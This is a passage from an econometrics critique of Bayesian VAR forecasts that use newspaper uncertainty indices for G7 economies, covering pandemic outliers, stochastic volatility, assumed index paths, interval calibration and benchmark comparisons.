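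Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it "may" do so. The caution makes sense because their 2020 estimate of how quickly volatility would decay came entirely from their prior. For forecasts made in 2022 or later, the choice between dropping the pandemic data and rescaling it matters much less.

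Rescaling applies the same $s_t$ to all five equations, which is a drawback in a mixed system like the G7 one. Even if the exchange rate moved no more than usual in April 2020, the method gives that observation almost no weight. Each country also needs its own scale factors, because unemployment did not jump everywhere as it did in the United States.

A more general remedy is to give every month less weight. Huber and Marcellino (2023), in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs*, do this by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, arguing that the model is always somewhat wrong. With the power $\alpha/(\alpha + T)$, the posterior keeps its usual closed form, but the $T$ months of data count as $\alpha T/(\alpha+T)$ months. Setting $\alpha = T$ halves the effective sample. In the worked example with a precision of 25 on both coefficients, halving $Z'Z$ and $Z'Y$ moves the lag coefficient from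 0.915 to 0.934 and the index coefficient from 0.129 to 0.093.

This method improved forecasts of US unemployment, inflation and the short-term interest rate. The gains were largest in small models and at longer horizons, and were generally larger when the evaluation included the pandemic. Both conditions apply to the G7 study. But the method reduces the weight of April 2020 and of an ordinary month by the same proportion, so on its own it gives little protection against a few extreme observations.

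### Letting the error variance change every month

The remedies above require the forecaster to know which months were abnormal. Stochastic volatility models estimate this from the data by letting the error variance follow its own random process. The simplest version, which Chan (2023), in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, recommends for its speed, scales the whole covariance matrix by one factor:

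$$\Sigma_t = e^{h_t}\,\Sigma, \qquad h_t = \phi h_{t-1} + \eta_t .$$

This works like Lenza and Primiceri's method with a scale factor of $e^{h_t/2}$ in every month. Given the path of $h_t$, the posterior for $B$ and $\Sigma$ still has a closed form. But the path adds one unknown for each month, so the forecaster needs a Markov chain that alternates between drawing $B$ and $\Sigma$ from that posterior and drawing the $h_t$ given $B$ and $\Sigma$.

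A single volatility factor for all variables is a rough approximation. For 14 US series, the most important common component explained about 66 percent of the movement in their volatilities. A more flexible version gives each series its own volatility, but it loses the closed form for $B$ because each equation weights the months differently, and its results can depend on the order of the variables. According to Chan, with dozens of variables the single-factor version takes minutes to compute and the flexible one takes hours. With five variables, the difference in computing time hardly matters.

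Standard stochastic volatility treats every change in volatility as persistent, which suits the long calm between the mid-1980s and 2007 better than a lockdown. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, add an outlier state for each variable and month. The state is normally 1, but with a small probability it multiplies the standard deviation of that month's error by a number between 2 and 20. Because the states are independent from month to month, a jump in volatility can last a single month. Their preferred version also gives the errors fat tails, to allow for smaller and more frequent outliers.

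They estimated these models on 16 monthly US series starting in 1959. With data up to April 2020, the constant-variance model forecast that payrolls would fall in May at an annual rate of 136 percent, or about 11 percent in a single month. The plain stochastic volatility model forecast a fall at an annual rate of 17.8 percent, and the preferred outlier model 20.1 percent. Payrolls rose in May, so all three forecasts were wrong, but the constant-variance forecast was by far the furthest off.

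The two volatility models differed mainly in the width of their forecast intervals. In the plain model, the standard deviation of the payroll error rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April, and the model projected that level forward. The outlier model's standard deviation reached about 90, but the part it treated as lasting peaked at roughly 12, so its intervals were much narrower.

The next table compares how well the models predicted one month ahead. Each entry is a model's sum of log predictive densities at the actual outcomes, minus that of the model with plain stochastic volatility, so a positive entry means the model predicted better than this baseline.

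| Forecasts made in | Constant variance | Outliers treated as missing | Outlier states | Outlier states and fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 to February 2021 | −9,200 | −783 | 335 | 244 |
| 1985–2007 | −385 | −7 | −10 | −42 |
| 2008–2014 | −236 | −56 | 30 | 22 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | −8,167 | −740 | 233 | 225 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | −618 | −66 | −1 | 3 |

The constant-variance model forecast worst in every period, including the calm one. Outlier states improved forecasts in turbulent years and slightly worsened them in quiet ones, and almost all of their gain in the pandemic came from its first four months. The third column shows the weakness of deleting extreme months. That model replaces past outliers, which it identifies by their distance from the median, but makes no allowance for new ones. Dummies for each pandemic month gave point forecasts similar to those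 of the outlier models, with much narrower intervals.

The choice matters less for forecasts one to two years ahead in ordinary times. Carriero and colleagues compared the preferred outlier model with plain stochastic volatility on forecasts from 1975 to 2017. The two models' RMSEs for unemployment differed by at most 2 percent, and the outlier model's RMSE for consumer prices was 3 percent worse at 24 months. The outlier model did better on the continuous ranked probability score, which grades the whole predictive distribution. At 24 months, its score was 11 percent better for the dollar-pound exchange rate, 3 percent better for consumer prices and 2 percent better for unemployment.

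A G7 forecaster who mainly wants point forecasts can keep the closed-form model and rescale or drop the worst months of 2020. For credible intervals, stochastic volatility is worth the extra simulation. In both cases, the forecaster should also re-estimate $\Gamma$ without those months, because a coefficient that loses most of its size was mainly a product of the pandemic.

### When estimated volatility enters the forecast itself

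In a stochastic volatility model the forecaster already has an estimate of how uncertain the economy is, and can use it as a regressor in place of a newspaper index. Pfarrhofer (2019), in *Measuring international uncertainty using global vector autoregressions with drifting parameters*, does this for all the G7 countries except Canada, with monthly data from 1991 to 2018. A common log-volatility $h_t$ sets the size of the shocks that the countries share, and also enters the equation for each country $i$:

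$$y_{i,t} = \text{lags of domestic and foreign variables} + \beta_{i,t}\,h_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Pfarrhofer justifies this approach by arguing that newspaper indices measure uncertainty with error, so treating them as exact data biases the results, and that estimating volatility and its effects in separate steps gives incorrect inference. In the estimates, a rise in uncertainty lowers prices, industrial production and share prices and raises unemployment, by amounts that differ between countries and over time. The approach still has the exogeneity problem, because it assumes that $h_t$ is unrelated to the other shocks of the same month, much the same assumption as the one behind $\Gamma x_t$.

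Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, use 20 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2024. Each series depends on its own lags and those of the others, on three common factors, and on its own volatility:

$$y_{i,t} = \text{lags} + \text{factors} + \beta_i\,\sigma_{i,t} + \sigma_{i,t}\,\varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Dividing the equation by $\sigma_{i,t}$ turns the volatility term into the constant $\beta_i$, so a quarter like 2020Q2 counts no more toward the estimate of $\beta_i$ than any other quarter. This is an advantage over using a newspaper index in a constant-variance model.

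The table gives some of their estimates, with all series standardised.

| Series | $\beta$ | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | −0.19 | −0.35 to −0.03 |
| Industrial production growth | −0.65 | −1.18 to −0.25 |
| Payroll growth | −0.19 | −0.39 to −0.00 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.25 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.12 | −0.26 to 0.54 |
| Federal funds rate | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.32 |
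| Dollar-pound exchange rate growth | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |

Volatility has a clear negative effect on seven series, all of them measures of real activity. For the series closest to the variables in the G7 study, every interval includes zero. A negative $\beta$ may partly reflect skew in the errors, because the model estimates volatility from their size, and the largest errors in output and employment are mostly sudden falls.

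Hiraki and colleagues then forecast from 2000 onward, re-estimating every quarter, and compared the results with a 20-variable stochastic volatility VAR. Their models started poorly in early 2008 but overtook the benchmark within a few quarters for interest rates and prices. In 2020–21 they generally beat the benchmark one quarter ahead, but four quarters ahead they were consistently worse for two measures of producer prices.

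The volatility term's contribution is less clear. Hiraki and colleagues' main comparison covers eight series: prices, wages, the federal funds rate and interest rate spreads. None of these is among the seven with a clear volatility effect, so the gains probably came more from the common factors. They describe the term's benefit before the pandemic as modest. It was larger in 2020–21, when a version with the term gave the best density forecasts for the federal funds rate and for the spread between it and the three-month Treasury rate.

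Estimation also takes more computation. The sampler ran for 30,000 draws to let the chain settle and then for 170,000 more. For the volatility effect on industrial production, the draws are so strongly correlated that 167 of them are worth one independent draw, whereas direct sampling in the conjugate model makes every draw independent.

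## Forecasting when future uncertainty is unknown

A forecast starts from the last month of data, $T$, and moves ahead one month at a time. For each posterior draw $s$ of the coefficients and the error covariance, the recursion is

$$y_{T+h}^{(s)} = \mu^{(s)} + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\Phi_i^{(s)}\, y_{T+h-i}^{(s)} + \Gamma^{(s)} x_{T+h} + u_{T+h}^{(s)}, \qquad u_{T+h}^{(s)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma^{(s)}).$$

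Values of $y$ dated $T$ or earlier are data, and later ones come from previous forecast steps. The model therefore generates future unemployment and inflation itself, but it has no equation for $x$. A 24-month forecast with four indices needs 96 future index values that are unknown at the forecast origin. The forecasting function in Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak's package requires a future value of every exogenous variable for every month of the forecast.

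With one lag, the part of the forecast that depends on the assumed path is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h}\Phi_1^{\,h-j}\,\Gamma\, x_{T+j}.$$

These are the dynamic multipliers described earlier, applied to each month's index value. The one-equation unemployment example, with a lag coefficient of 0.915 and an index coefficient of 0.129, shows how large the total can become. If the index is one unit higher in each of the next 12 months, the forecast for month 12 rises by

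$$0.129 \times \frac{1 - 0.915^{12}}{1 - 0.915} \approx 1.00.$$

The next table repeats this for the other priors in that example and also gives the effect of a rise that lasts 24 months.

| Prior precision | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None (least squares) | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| 25 on the lag, 0 on the index | 1.45 | 1.89 |
| 25 on the lag, 25 on the index | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 25 on the lag, 2,500 on the index | 0.03 | 0.05 |

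With the very tight prior in the last row, the forecaster can put almost any path for the index into the model without changing the forecast. With a flat prior on the index, the path matters more than under least squares, even though the index coefficient is slightly smaller. This is because the prior on the lag makes unemployment more persistent, so the effect of each month's uncertainty lasts longer. Most of the G7 models combine these two priors by setting $\lambda_5 = 0$ in the software.

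### Ways to supply the path

Suppose that in the last month of data, unemployment is at its average and the index is two units above its average. The table shows the 12-month unemployment forecast, relative to the average, under different assumptions about the index. All rows use the coefficients 0.915 and 0.129.

| Assumed path of the index | Forecast for month 12 |
|---|---|
| Returns to its average at once | 0.00 |
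| Realised values, if the index stayed at 2 for two months and then fell to its average | 0.20 |
| Forecast from its own past, with a coefficient of 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Joint model, in which unemployment also raises the index with a coefficient of 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Repeats the last 12 months, if the index was at its average for nine of them and at 2 for three | 0.71 |
| Stays at 2 | 2.00 |

The forecasts range from no change to a rise of two points, with the same data and the same coefficients.

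Realised values of the newspaper-based uncertainty index are available only in hindsight. They help check the equation by showing how well it would have forecast unemployment if the forecaster had known the index. But a forecaster in March 2022 did not know what newspapers would write over the next two years, so accuracy measured with realised values overstates what the model could have done at the time.

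Holding the last value constant is a strong assumption for an index that normally falls back after a spike. Suppose the index follows its own past with a coefficient of 0.7 and monthly errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An index at 2 should fall to 1.4 next month, so staying at 2 requires an upward surprise of 0.6, or 1.2 standard deviations. Staying there for a year requires twelve such surprises, and the chance that twelve errors average at least that much is about one in 60,000. The assumption is much safer for an index that moves slowly, as logged policy uncertainty does in some countries.

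A separate model for the indices solves this problem and produces a spread of possible paths. The four indices tend to jump together, so the forecaster should draw their errors jointly. Normal errors would almost never generate a month like September 2001 for geopolitical risk. Drawing whole months of past errors at random preserves both the spikes and the joint jumps. The remaining weakness is the strong exogeneity assumption that unemployment has no influence on the index, which lowers the forecast in the table from 0.38 to 0.28.

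Using only last month's indices, as described earlier, removes the need for an assumption only in the first month ahead. To avoid the path altogether at a 12-month horizon, the newest index in the equation has to be at least 12 months old:

$$y_{t+12} = \mu_{12} + A\, y_t + G\, x_t + e_{t+12}.$$

Forecasters call this a direct forecast, and it has the same form as the local projections mentioned earlier. In the joint model of the table, its coefficient on the index would be about 0.19, which gives the same forecast of 0.38 without a future path for the index. Direct forecasting requires a separate regression for each horizon $h$. Each regression loses $h$ months of data, its errors overlap from one month to the next, and the forecasts for months 12 and 13 may be inconsistent with each other.

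A joint VAR forecasts the uncertainty indices along with the other variables. Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, use such a model for monthly oil prices from 1975 to 2025, with measures of uncertainty and financial conditions among the variables. The right-hand side contains only an intercept and lags of the model's own variables, so they can iterate each posterior draw forward without assuming future values of uncertainty.

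A joint VAR has to handle missing data at the end of the sample, since October's index arrives before October's unemployment rate. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak treat late releases in their joint model as unknowns and draw them along with the coefficients during estimation. The forecasts for later months therefore reflect the uncertainty about October's unemployment rate.

### Scenarios

Central banks often want to know what would happen if uncertainty stayed high. When the uncertainty indices are exogenous, the forecaster can easily answer this by choosing two paths for them, running the recursion with each, and reporting the difference between the forecasts. If both runs use the same draws of the coefficients and the shocks, the shocks cancel and only the effect of the path remains.

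In a joint VAR the indices are outcomes, so the forecaster has to look for future shocks that produce the assumed path. *Taking the Highway or the Green Road? (2025)*, which forecasts temperatures under alternative climate scenarios, writes the assumptions as linear restrictions on the future path of the variables. If $\varepsilon$ collects all future shocks, scaled to be independent with variance one, the restrictions take the form $R\varepsilon = r$, where $r$ is the gap between the assumed path and the ordinary forecast. The smallest shocks that satisfy them are

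$$\varepsilon^{*} = R'(RR')^{-1} r .$$

The two methods can give different forecasts for the same assumed path of the uncertainty index. In the exogenous model, an index value assumed for month 6 has no effect on the forecasts for months 1 to 5. In the joint model it does if the economy helps to predict the index, because high uncertainty in month 6 then makes a weak economy in months 1 to 5 more likely. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) mentions in a footnote that a forecaster can instead treat the conditioned variable as an exogenous, deterministic process over the forecast period. A VAR with exogenous indices treats them this way over the whole sample as well.

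The same paper separates two decisions in building an uncertainty scenario. The first is whether to fix the index at exact values or only keep it within a range. A range suits newspaper indices better, since few people have a view on whether policy uncertainty will be 240 or 260, but many would assume that it stays above 200. The second is whether the cause of the scenario matters. An ordinary conditional forecast uses the mix of shocks most likely to have produced the path, whereas structural scenario analysis allows only certain shocks, such as financial ones, to depart from their usual distribution. In an exogenous model, $\Gamma$ is the same whatever moved the index, so a rise caused by a war has the same effect on the forecast as an equal rise caused by a tariff dispute.

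A scenario can also be so extreme that the model's forecast is of little use. The required shocks $\varepsilon^{*}$ help detect this because they are measured in standard deviations. One scenario in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) needs an initial oil price shock of about six standard deviations, which pushes the required shocks much further from their usual distribution. The exogenous model provides no such check because it has no distribution for the indices, so a forecaster can enter an index of 2,000 and get a forecast that looks like any other.

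Exact conditions also narrow the forecast intervals, since the model treats the path as known. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) avoids this by imposing the conditions only on the means and keeping the variances of the ordinary forecast. This is sensible when the scenario describes a typical path rather than a certain one.

### The path behind the G7 forecasts

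Sengupta and colleagues list scenarios and auxiliary forecasting models as ways to fill in unknown future indices. For their forecast intervals they use neither. They repeat the last $H$ months of the training data,

$$x_{T+h} = x_{T-H+h}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, H,$$

where $H$ is the length of the forecast. The 24-month forecasts start from March 2022, so the assumed indices for April 2022 to March 2024 are those of April 2020 to March 2022. The model is thus told that the uncertainty of the early pandemic returns the following month, and that the news about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 comes round again in February 2024. The 12-month forecasts appear to start from March 2023, because the percentage errors for Canada's interest rate imply a rate of about 5 percent in the test months. In that case, their path repeats the year of high inflation and rapid interest rate rises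 that had just ended.

The rule avoids data leakage, as the paper notes, because it uses no information from after the forecast origin. It also has two modest advantages. It preserves seasonal patterns, since a forecast for April uses an index value from an earlier April, and it keeps the four indices' usual tendency to move together. But it forecasts uncertainty poorly. It ignores the indices' levels at the origin and produces a jump in the first month, and its quality depends on what happened during the previous $H$ months.

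After a crisis, the rule harms the forecast most at the start of the path, because the effects there have the longest time to build up. In the one-equation example, an index that begins three units above average and falls back by a tenth each month raises the unemployment forecast by 1.6 after 12 months and by 1.0 after 24. Assuming average uncertainty would add nothing to the forecast. The size of the effect in the actual G7 models depends on $\Gamma$, and it would be zero in any model where setting $\lambda_5 = 0$ really removed the indices.

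The article states this rule only for the intervals. The recursion for the point forecasts contains $x_{T+h}$ without saying which values fill it. If the point forecasts used the newspaper index values recorded later, every error in the accuracy tables would rest on information that a forecaster in March 2022 lacked. If they used the repeated months, the comparison would be fair but would partly measure how well the pandemic approximated 2022 and 2023. The matrix of future exogenous values that the released code passes to the forecasting routine would show which were used, and is worth checking before relying on the reported gains.

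### Simulating the full predictive distribution

A proper Bayesian interval comes from simulating many possible futures. Each one takes the following steps:

1. Draw $\Sigma$ and then $B$ from the posterior.
2. Draw a path for the indices from their own model, or keep the path fixed if the forecast is a scenario.
3. For each month ahead, draw five correlated shocks with covariance $\Sigma$ and apply the recursion, feeding the result into the next month.

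After several thousand repetitions, the average of the simulated futures is the point forecast and their quantiles give the intervals. The simulated futures differ because the coefficients are uncertain, the indices could take other paths, and new shocks hit the economy each month.

The one-equation example gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. It uses the error variance of 0.143 from before, starts with the index two units above average, and lets the index follow its own past as in the table of paths, with monthly errors of 0.5. The 50 percent interval for month 12 then has these approximate widths:

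| What varies between simulations | Standard deviation | Width of 50 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks only | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| Shocks and coefficients | 0.91 | 1.23 |
| Shocks, coefficients and index path | 1.02 | 1.37 |

Future shocks account for most of the spread here. A 50 percent interval that allowed only for them would contain the outcome about 44 percent of the time. Uncertainty about the path of the index adds more to the spread than uncertainty about the coefficients, which is typical only of models with few parameters. In a five-variable model with a loose prior, coefficient uncertainty matters much more, especially two years ahead.

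None of these simulations widens the forecast distribution much when uncertainty is high, because the indices shift its centre through $\Gamma$ while $\Sigma$ is the same in calm and turbulent months. There is evidence that this misses part of uncertainty's effect. In Bjørnland and colleagues' sample, a measure of financial uncertainty has almost no correlation with the level of the oil price (0.02) but a correlation of −0.28 with its skewness, so high uncertainty tends to go with a longer lower tail. Their model, which estimates separate coefficients for each part of the distribution, improved forecasts of the lower tail by 10 to 25 percent, and the uncertainty and financial variables were strong predictors there. For the median, the gain over an ordinary BVAR was only 2 to 5 percent. The upper tail was harder to forecast, and models with stochastic volatility usually did better there.

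### The intervals in the G7 study

The method section of the G7 study describes a full simulation with a new parameter draw for each path. The reported intervals come from a simpler procedure:

- The coefficients and $\Sigma$ stay fixed at their posterior means.
- The indices follow the single repeated path.
- The authors draw 1,000 sets of future shocks and run the recursion with each.
- They shift all the simulated paths so that the centre matches the point forecast.
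- They discard values outside economically possible limits, such as negative unemployment.
- They take the shortest interval that contains the point forecast and at least half of the remaining values.

A thousand draws are enough for a 50 percent interval, since the simulation error in its width is about 4 percent. Fixing the coefficients and the path is a more serious problem because it omits two of the three sources of spread in the table above.

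The shift is harder to interpret. A forecast computed at the posterior means should differ only slightly from the average forecast over posterior draws, because the recursion is linear in the shocks and only moderately nonlinear in the coefficients. If the shift is large, the point forecast and the intervals come from different models or different index paths, or the point forecast averages over a selected set of draws. Moving the interval hides such a mismatch without correcting it. Reporting the average size of the shift for each country would be easy and informative.

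Discarding impossible values also changes what the interval means. If the limits remove 40 percent of the simulated values, a 50 percent interval covers only 30 percent of the model's original distribution. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a low acceptance rate can indicate a misspecified model.

They report the average width of the 50 percent intervals over the 24 months. The table lists some of these widths alongside the range of the data from 1995 to 2024 and the RMSE of the 24-month forecasts.

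| Series | Average width | Lowest and highest value in the data | RMSE | Width divided by RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK unemployment | 2.3 | 3.5 to 9.0 | 0.22 | 10 |
| French unemployment | 36.0 | 6.5 to 13.2 | 0.38 | 95 |
| UK inflation | 5.9 | 0.2 to 9.6 | 2.27 | 2.6 |
| French inflation | 33.0 | −0.7 to 6.3 | 2.29 | 14 |
| Japanese inflation | 55.5 | −2.6 to 4.4 | 1.93 | 29 |
| US interest rate | 4.2 | 0.1 to 6.7 | 3.05 | 1.4 |
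| French interest rate | 21.8 | −0.6 to 8.1 | 2.74 | 8 |
| German real exchange rate | 4.7 | 94 to 127 | 2.22 | 2.1 |
| Japanese real exchange rate | 18.4 | 71 to 194 | 17.37 | 1.1 |

With normal errors, a calibrated 50 percent interval is about 1.35 times as wide as the RMSE. Each RMSE comes from a single stretch of 24 months, so a ratio of 1 or 3 would not be alarming. The intervals for the US interest rate and the two exchange rates look reasonable, as do those for the oil price, which are 19 to 21 dollars wide in every country.

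The French and Japanese results cannot be right. Unemployment cannot be negative, so an interval for French unemployment that is 36 points wide on average must have an upper end of at least 36 percent on average, yet the rate never exceeded 13.2 percent in three decades. This interval is meant to be the central half of the distribution, and most of the other half would have to lie higher still. For Japanese inflation, the central interval is eight times as wide as the whole range of the data.

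A simple calculation shows how far off these widths are. If a series follows a random walk with monthly errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average width of a 50 percent interval over 24 months is

$$1.35\,\sigma \times \frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24}\sqrt{h} \approx 4.5\,\sigma .$$

An oil price interval of 20 dollars therefore implies monthly errors of about 4.40 dollars, which is plausible. The French unemployment interval implies monthly errors of about 8 percentage points, and the Japanese inflation interval about 12 points. Even the narrowest unemployment interval, for the United Kingdom, implies monthly errors of 0.5 points, several times the usual monthly change in an unemployment rate.

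The procedure leaves out parameter and path uncertainty, so its intervals should be too narrow if anything, and the excess width must come from the fixed values. The posterior mean of $\Sigma$ may be far too large. The inflated scale factors described earlier do not obviously explain the excess, because they would widen the exchange rate intervals most, and those are among the more sensible ones. An unstable coefficient matrix could also widen the intervals, but with ordinary monthly errors of 0.2 points, shocks to French unemployment would have to grow by roughly 30 percent a month, which the study's stability check should rule out. Printing the diagonal of $\Sigma$ for the French and Japanese models would probably show the source of the problem.

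Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the predictive distributions are "well-calibrated" because the intervals include the realised values in a majority of cases. This is the wrong standard, since a 50 percent interval is calibrated if it contains the outcome half of the time. An interval for French unemployment that reaches 36 percent will contain the outcome nearly always, which counts against calibration just as much as containing it too rarely would. Sengupta and colleagues also go too far when they read narrower intervals as a sign of greater precision, because a narrow interval is useful only if it has the right coverage.

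A better test would repeat the forecast from many origins and compute, for each horizon, the share of outcomes inside the interval. Even this test has little power at 24 months. If the first origin comes after ten years of data, only about eight separate two-year windows remain in the training data, so the observed coverage of a calibrated 50 percent interval could easily lie between 15 and 85 percent for one country. Pooling the seven countries helps less than seven independent samples would, because they all went through the same oil price swings, financial crisis and pandemic. At one to six months there are many more independent windows, so the test provides much more information about calibration.

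### Unit roots and the stability filter

The G7 study forecasts using only parameter draws for which the system is stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of the companion matrix are smaller than one in absolute value. The companion matrix is a larger matrix built by stacking the lag coefficients, and with one lag it is just $\Phi_1$. Shocks fade when an eigenvalue is below one in absolute value, last forever when it is exactly one, and grow when it exceeds one.

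The rule conflicts with the random-walk prior and with the sum-of-coefficients rows, whose weight $\mu_5$ is positive in 13 of the 14 models and equal to one in 11. A forecaster who chooses these settings believes that unit roots are likely, but the filter then gives them a probability of zero.

The share of draws the filter keeps depends on the number of persistent variables. In the earlier example, with a posterior mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the filter kept 84 percent of the draws for a single coefficient. With five such own-lag coefficients and no links between the variables, it keeps only 42 percent, because all five must be below one. If the posterior means were exactly one, it would keep 3 percent. The filter removes the most draws when both the data and the prior favor series that behave like random walks. The remaining draws come from the posterior under a different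 prior, truncated at one. The formulas for the posterior, and any marginal likelihood computed from them, do not account for this truncation.

The filter usually has a modest effect on a two-year forecast. With the posterior above, a series that starts 3 points from its long-run level should still be 2.4 points away after 24 months, or 2.2 with the filter. The difference would be larger at longer horizons or with a looser posterior. If the point forecast averages only the draws that survive the filter, it will also not match the posterior mean of the coefficients, which the closed-form formula computes from all the draws. Shifting the intervals to match the point forecast may be partly a response to this mismatch.

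Sengupta and colleagues justify the rule by the need for well-defined long-run dynamics, but a 24-month forecast doesn't depend on those. A coefficient of 1.01 enlarges an initial gap by only 27 percent over two years, though even that may be wrong. A forecaster at these horizons can keep every draw and check whether the extreme ones distort the quantiles. If they do, it is cleaner to discard only draws with an eigenvalue above, say, 1.02, and report the share removed.

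For series that return to a level or trend, such as inflation in the United States, France and Italy according to the study's stationarity tests, the better remedy is the prior mean below one mentioned earlier, together with a smaller $\mu_5$. The prior would then be more consistent with the data, and fewer draws would need to be discarded.

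## Testing whether the uncertainty indices improve the forecasts

To find out what the indices contribute, a forecaster can estimate the same BVAR twice, once with the four index columns in $Z$ and once without them. Both versions use the same five macroeconomic series, lag length, prior on the lags, and estimation and test months. If a grid search sets the tightness parameters, both versions should go through the same search, because the best prior on the lags may change once the indices explain part of the movement in the series. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the indices.

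The model with indices needs two runs, one with the index values later computed from newspaper coverage and one with only values that a forecaster could have predicted at the forecast origin. If the first run doesn't beat the model without indices, the indices probably hold little information about these series, and better forecasts of the indices would not help. If only the second run doesn't beat the model without indices, the indices matter but the forecaster learns their values too late.

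### Benchmarks, origins and data

The test also needs two simple benchmarks, a no-change forecast and an autoregression, which forecasts each series from its own past. Beating an overfitted VAR is weak evidence, since Litterman's least squares VAR was mostly less accurate than the no-change forecast. A tight random-walk prior pulls a BVAR close to the no-change forecast, so the ratio of the BVAR's errors to the no-change errors shows how much the rest of the model adds.

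The number of forecast origins limits what any test can detect. Suppose two models have forecast errors with a variance of about one and a correlation of 0.95, which is plausible for two versions of the same BVAR. The difference between their squared errors then has a standard deviation of

$$2\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = 0.62 .$$

If the indices cut the mean squared error by 5 percent, it takes about 420 independent forecasts for the average gain to be 1.645 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold at the 10 percent level. The G7 training data contain only eight separate two-year windows, so the indices would have to cut the mean squared error by 36 percent to reach that threshold. A modest gain at 24 months is therefore practically impossible to prove for one country, but a test at one to six months has a much better chance of detecting one.

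Each forecast should use the macroeconomic data and uncertainty indices as published at the forecast origin, because statistical offices revise output and employment figures. Some uncertainty measures change even more, as the evidence below shows.

### Scores and tests

For point forecasts, the ratio of two RMSEs is enough. For whole distributions, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

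$$\mathrm{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac12\, E|X - X'| ,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. A lower score is better. The score is in the units of the series, and if the forecast is a single number it equals the absolute error. For a calibrated normal distribution it averages about 0.56 times the RMSE, which gives a quick check on published scores.

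The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether two models' losses differ by more than chance. With $d_t$ as the difference between the losses at origin $t$, usually squared errors, the statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / N}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $N$ the number of forecasts and $\hat V$ an estimate of the variance that allows for correlation between neighbouring forecasts. Its sign shows which model did better. Forecasts 24 months ahead from consecutive origins share 23 months of shocks, so $\hat V$ has to allow for a lot of correlation.

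The test needs care when one model contains the other, as here. If the indices are useless, the larger model still estimates coefficients for them, and this noise makes its forecasts slightly worse on average. The Clark-West test corrects for the noise by averaging

$$e_{0,t}^2 - \big[e_{1,t}^2 - (\hat y_{0,t} - \hat y_{1,t})^2\big],$$

where 0 marks the model without indices and 1 the model with them. Suppose the mean squared errors are 1.00 without indices and 1.01 with them, and the two forecasts differ by 0.04 in mean square. The corrected average is 1.00 − (1.01 − 0.04) = 0.03 in favour of the indices, although the forecasts with indices were less accurate. The Clark-West test is therefore right for asking whether the indices contain information, but a forecaster choosing a model should look at the uncorrected errors.

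### The fourteen benchmarks in the G7 study

Sengupta and colleagues compared SZBVARx with 14 other models, forecasting five variables in seven countries at horizons of 12 and 24 months. Three are econometric models: VARx, vector exponential smoothing, and a threshold VAR whose coefficients switch between regimes. Five use boosted decision trees, including CatBoostx, and six are neural networks. The 12 models with an "x" in their names can use the uncertainty indices. The comparison did not include a BVAR without the indices, a no-change forecast or an autoregression.

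VARx is the unshrunk counterpart of SZBVARx. In the 70 comparisons between them in the published tables, SZBVARx had the lower RMSE in 48 and VARx in 21, with one tie. The Canadian results described earlier fit this pattern, and so does Canadian inflation at 24 months, where the prior cut the RMSE from 2.76 to 1.31 points. These results are good evidence for shrinkage, but they don't show whether the indices improve the forecasts, because both models contain them (unless $\lambda_5 = 0$ removed them from 11 of the 14 SZBVARx models).

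Some of the other benchmarks are too weak to be informative. One neural network, BRNNx, missed the real exchange rate by 60 to 74 index points in every country except Japan. Its percentage errors imply forecasts of about 34, but the index never fell below 78 in those countries. At the 12-month horizon, vector exponential smoothing forecast a short-term interest rate of about −0.5 percent in France, Germany and Italy, when the actual rate was near 3.8 percent. A smoothing model starts from recent values, and the European Central Bank had been raising rates since July 2022, so this model's estimation data may have ended a year too early. If so, SZBVARx had a year more data than at least one competitor.

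The tables include a scaled error (MASE), but as defined it does not replace the missing no-change benchmark. Its formula divides the forecast error by the average error of a naive forecast over the estimation sample, which differs from the error of a no-change forecast over the test months. The published values do not fit this formula, however. For Canada's interest rate, vector exponential smoothing has RMSEs of 3.74 at 12 months and 3.99 at 24, but scaled errors of 50 and 20, so the divisor must be much smaller at 12 months. The extra year of estimation data at 12 months could lower a 27-year average by at most 4 percent, so the divisor probably comes from the test months instead.

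### One forecast origin per horizon

Sengupta and colleagues describe a "rolling window design", but their error formulas average over months 1 to $h$ after a single cut-off, so each published RMSE comes from one forecast path of 12 or 24 months. The test months for the 12-month forecast are also the second half of those for the 24-month forecast. All the test months fall between April 2022 and March 2024, when central banks raised interest rates sharply and inflation surged and then fell.

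The paper ranks the 15 models by RMSE for each of the 14 combinations of country and horizon, then averages the ranks. The table gives the mean ranks for SZBVARx and the range of its ranks across countries at each horizon, calculated from the published errors. The interest rate ranges leave out Japan, because its errors are rounded too coarsely to rank.

| Series | Mean rank | Ranks at 12 months | Ranks at 24 months |
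|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 2.71 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4 |
| Real exchange rate | 3.43 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 9 |
| Interest rate | 5.14 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 14 |
| Oil price | 2.00 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Inflation | 5.14 | 2 to 15 | 1 to 2 |

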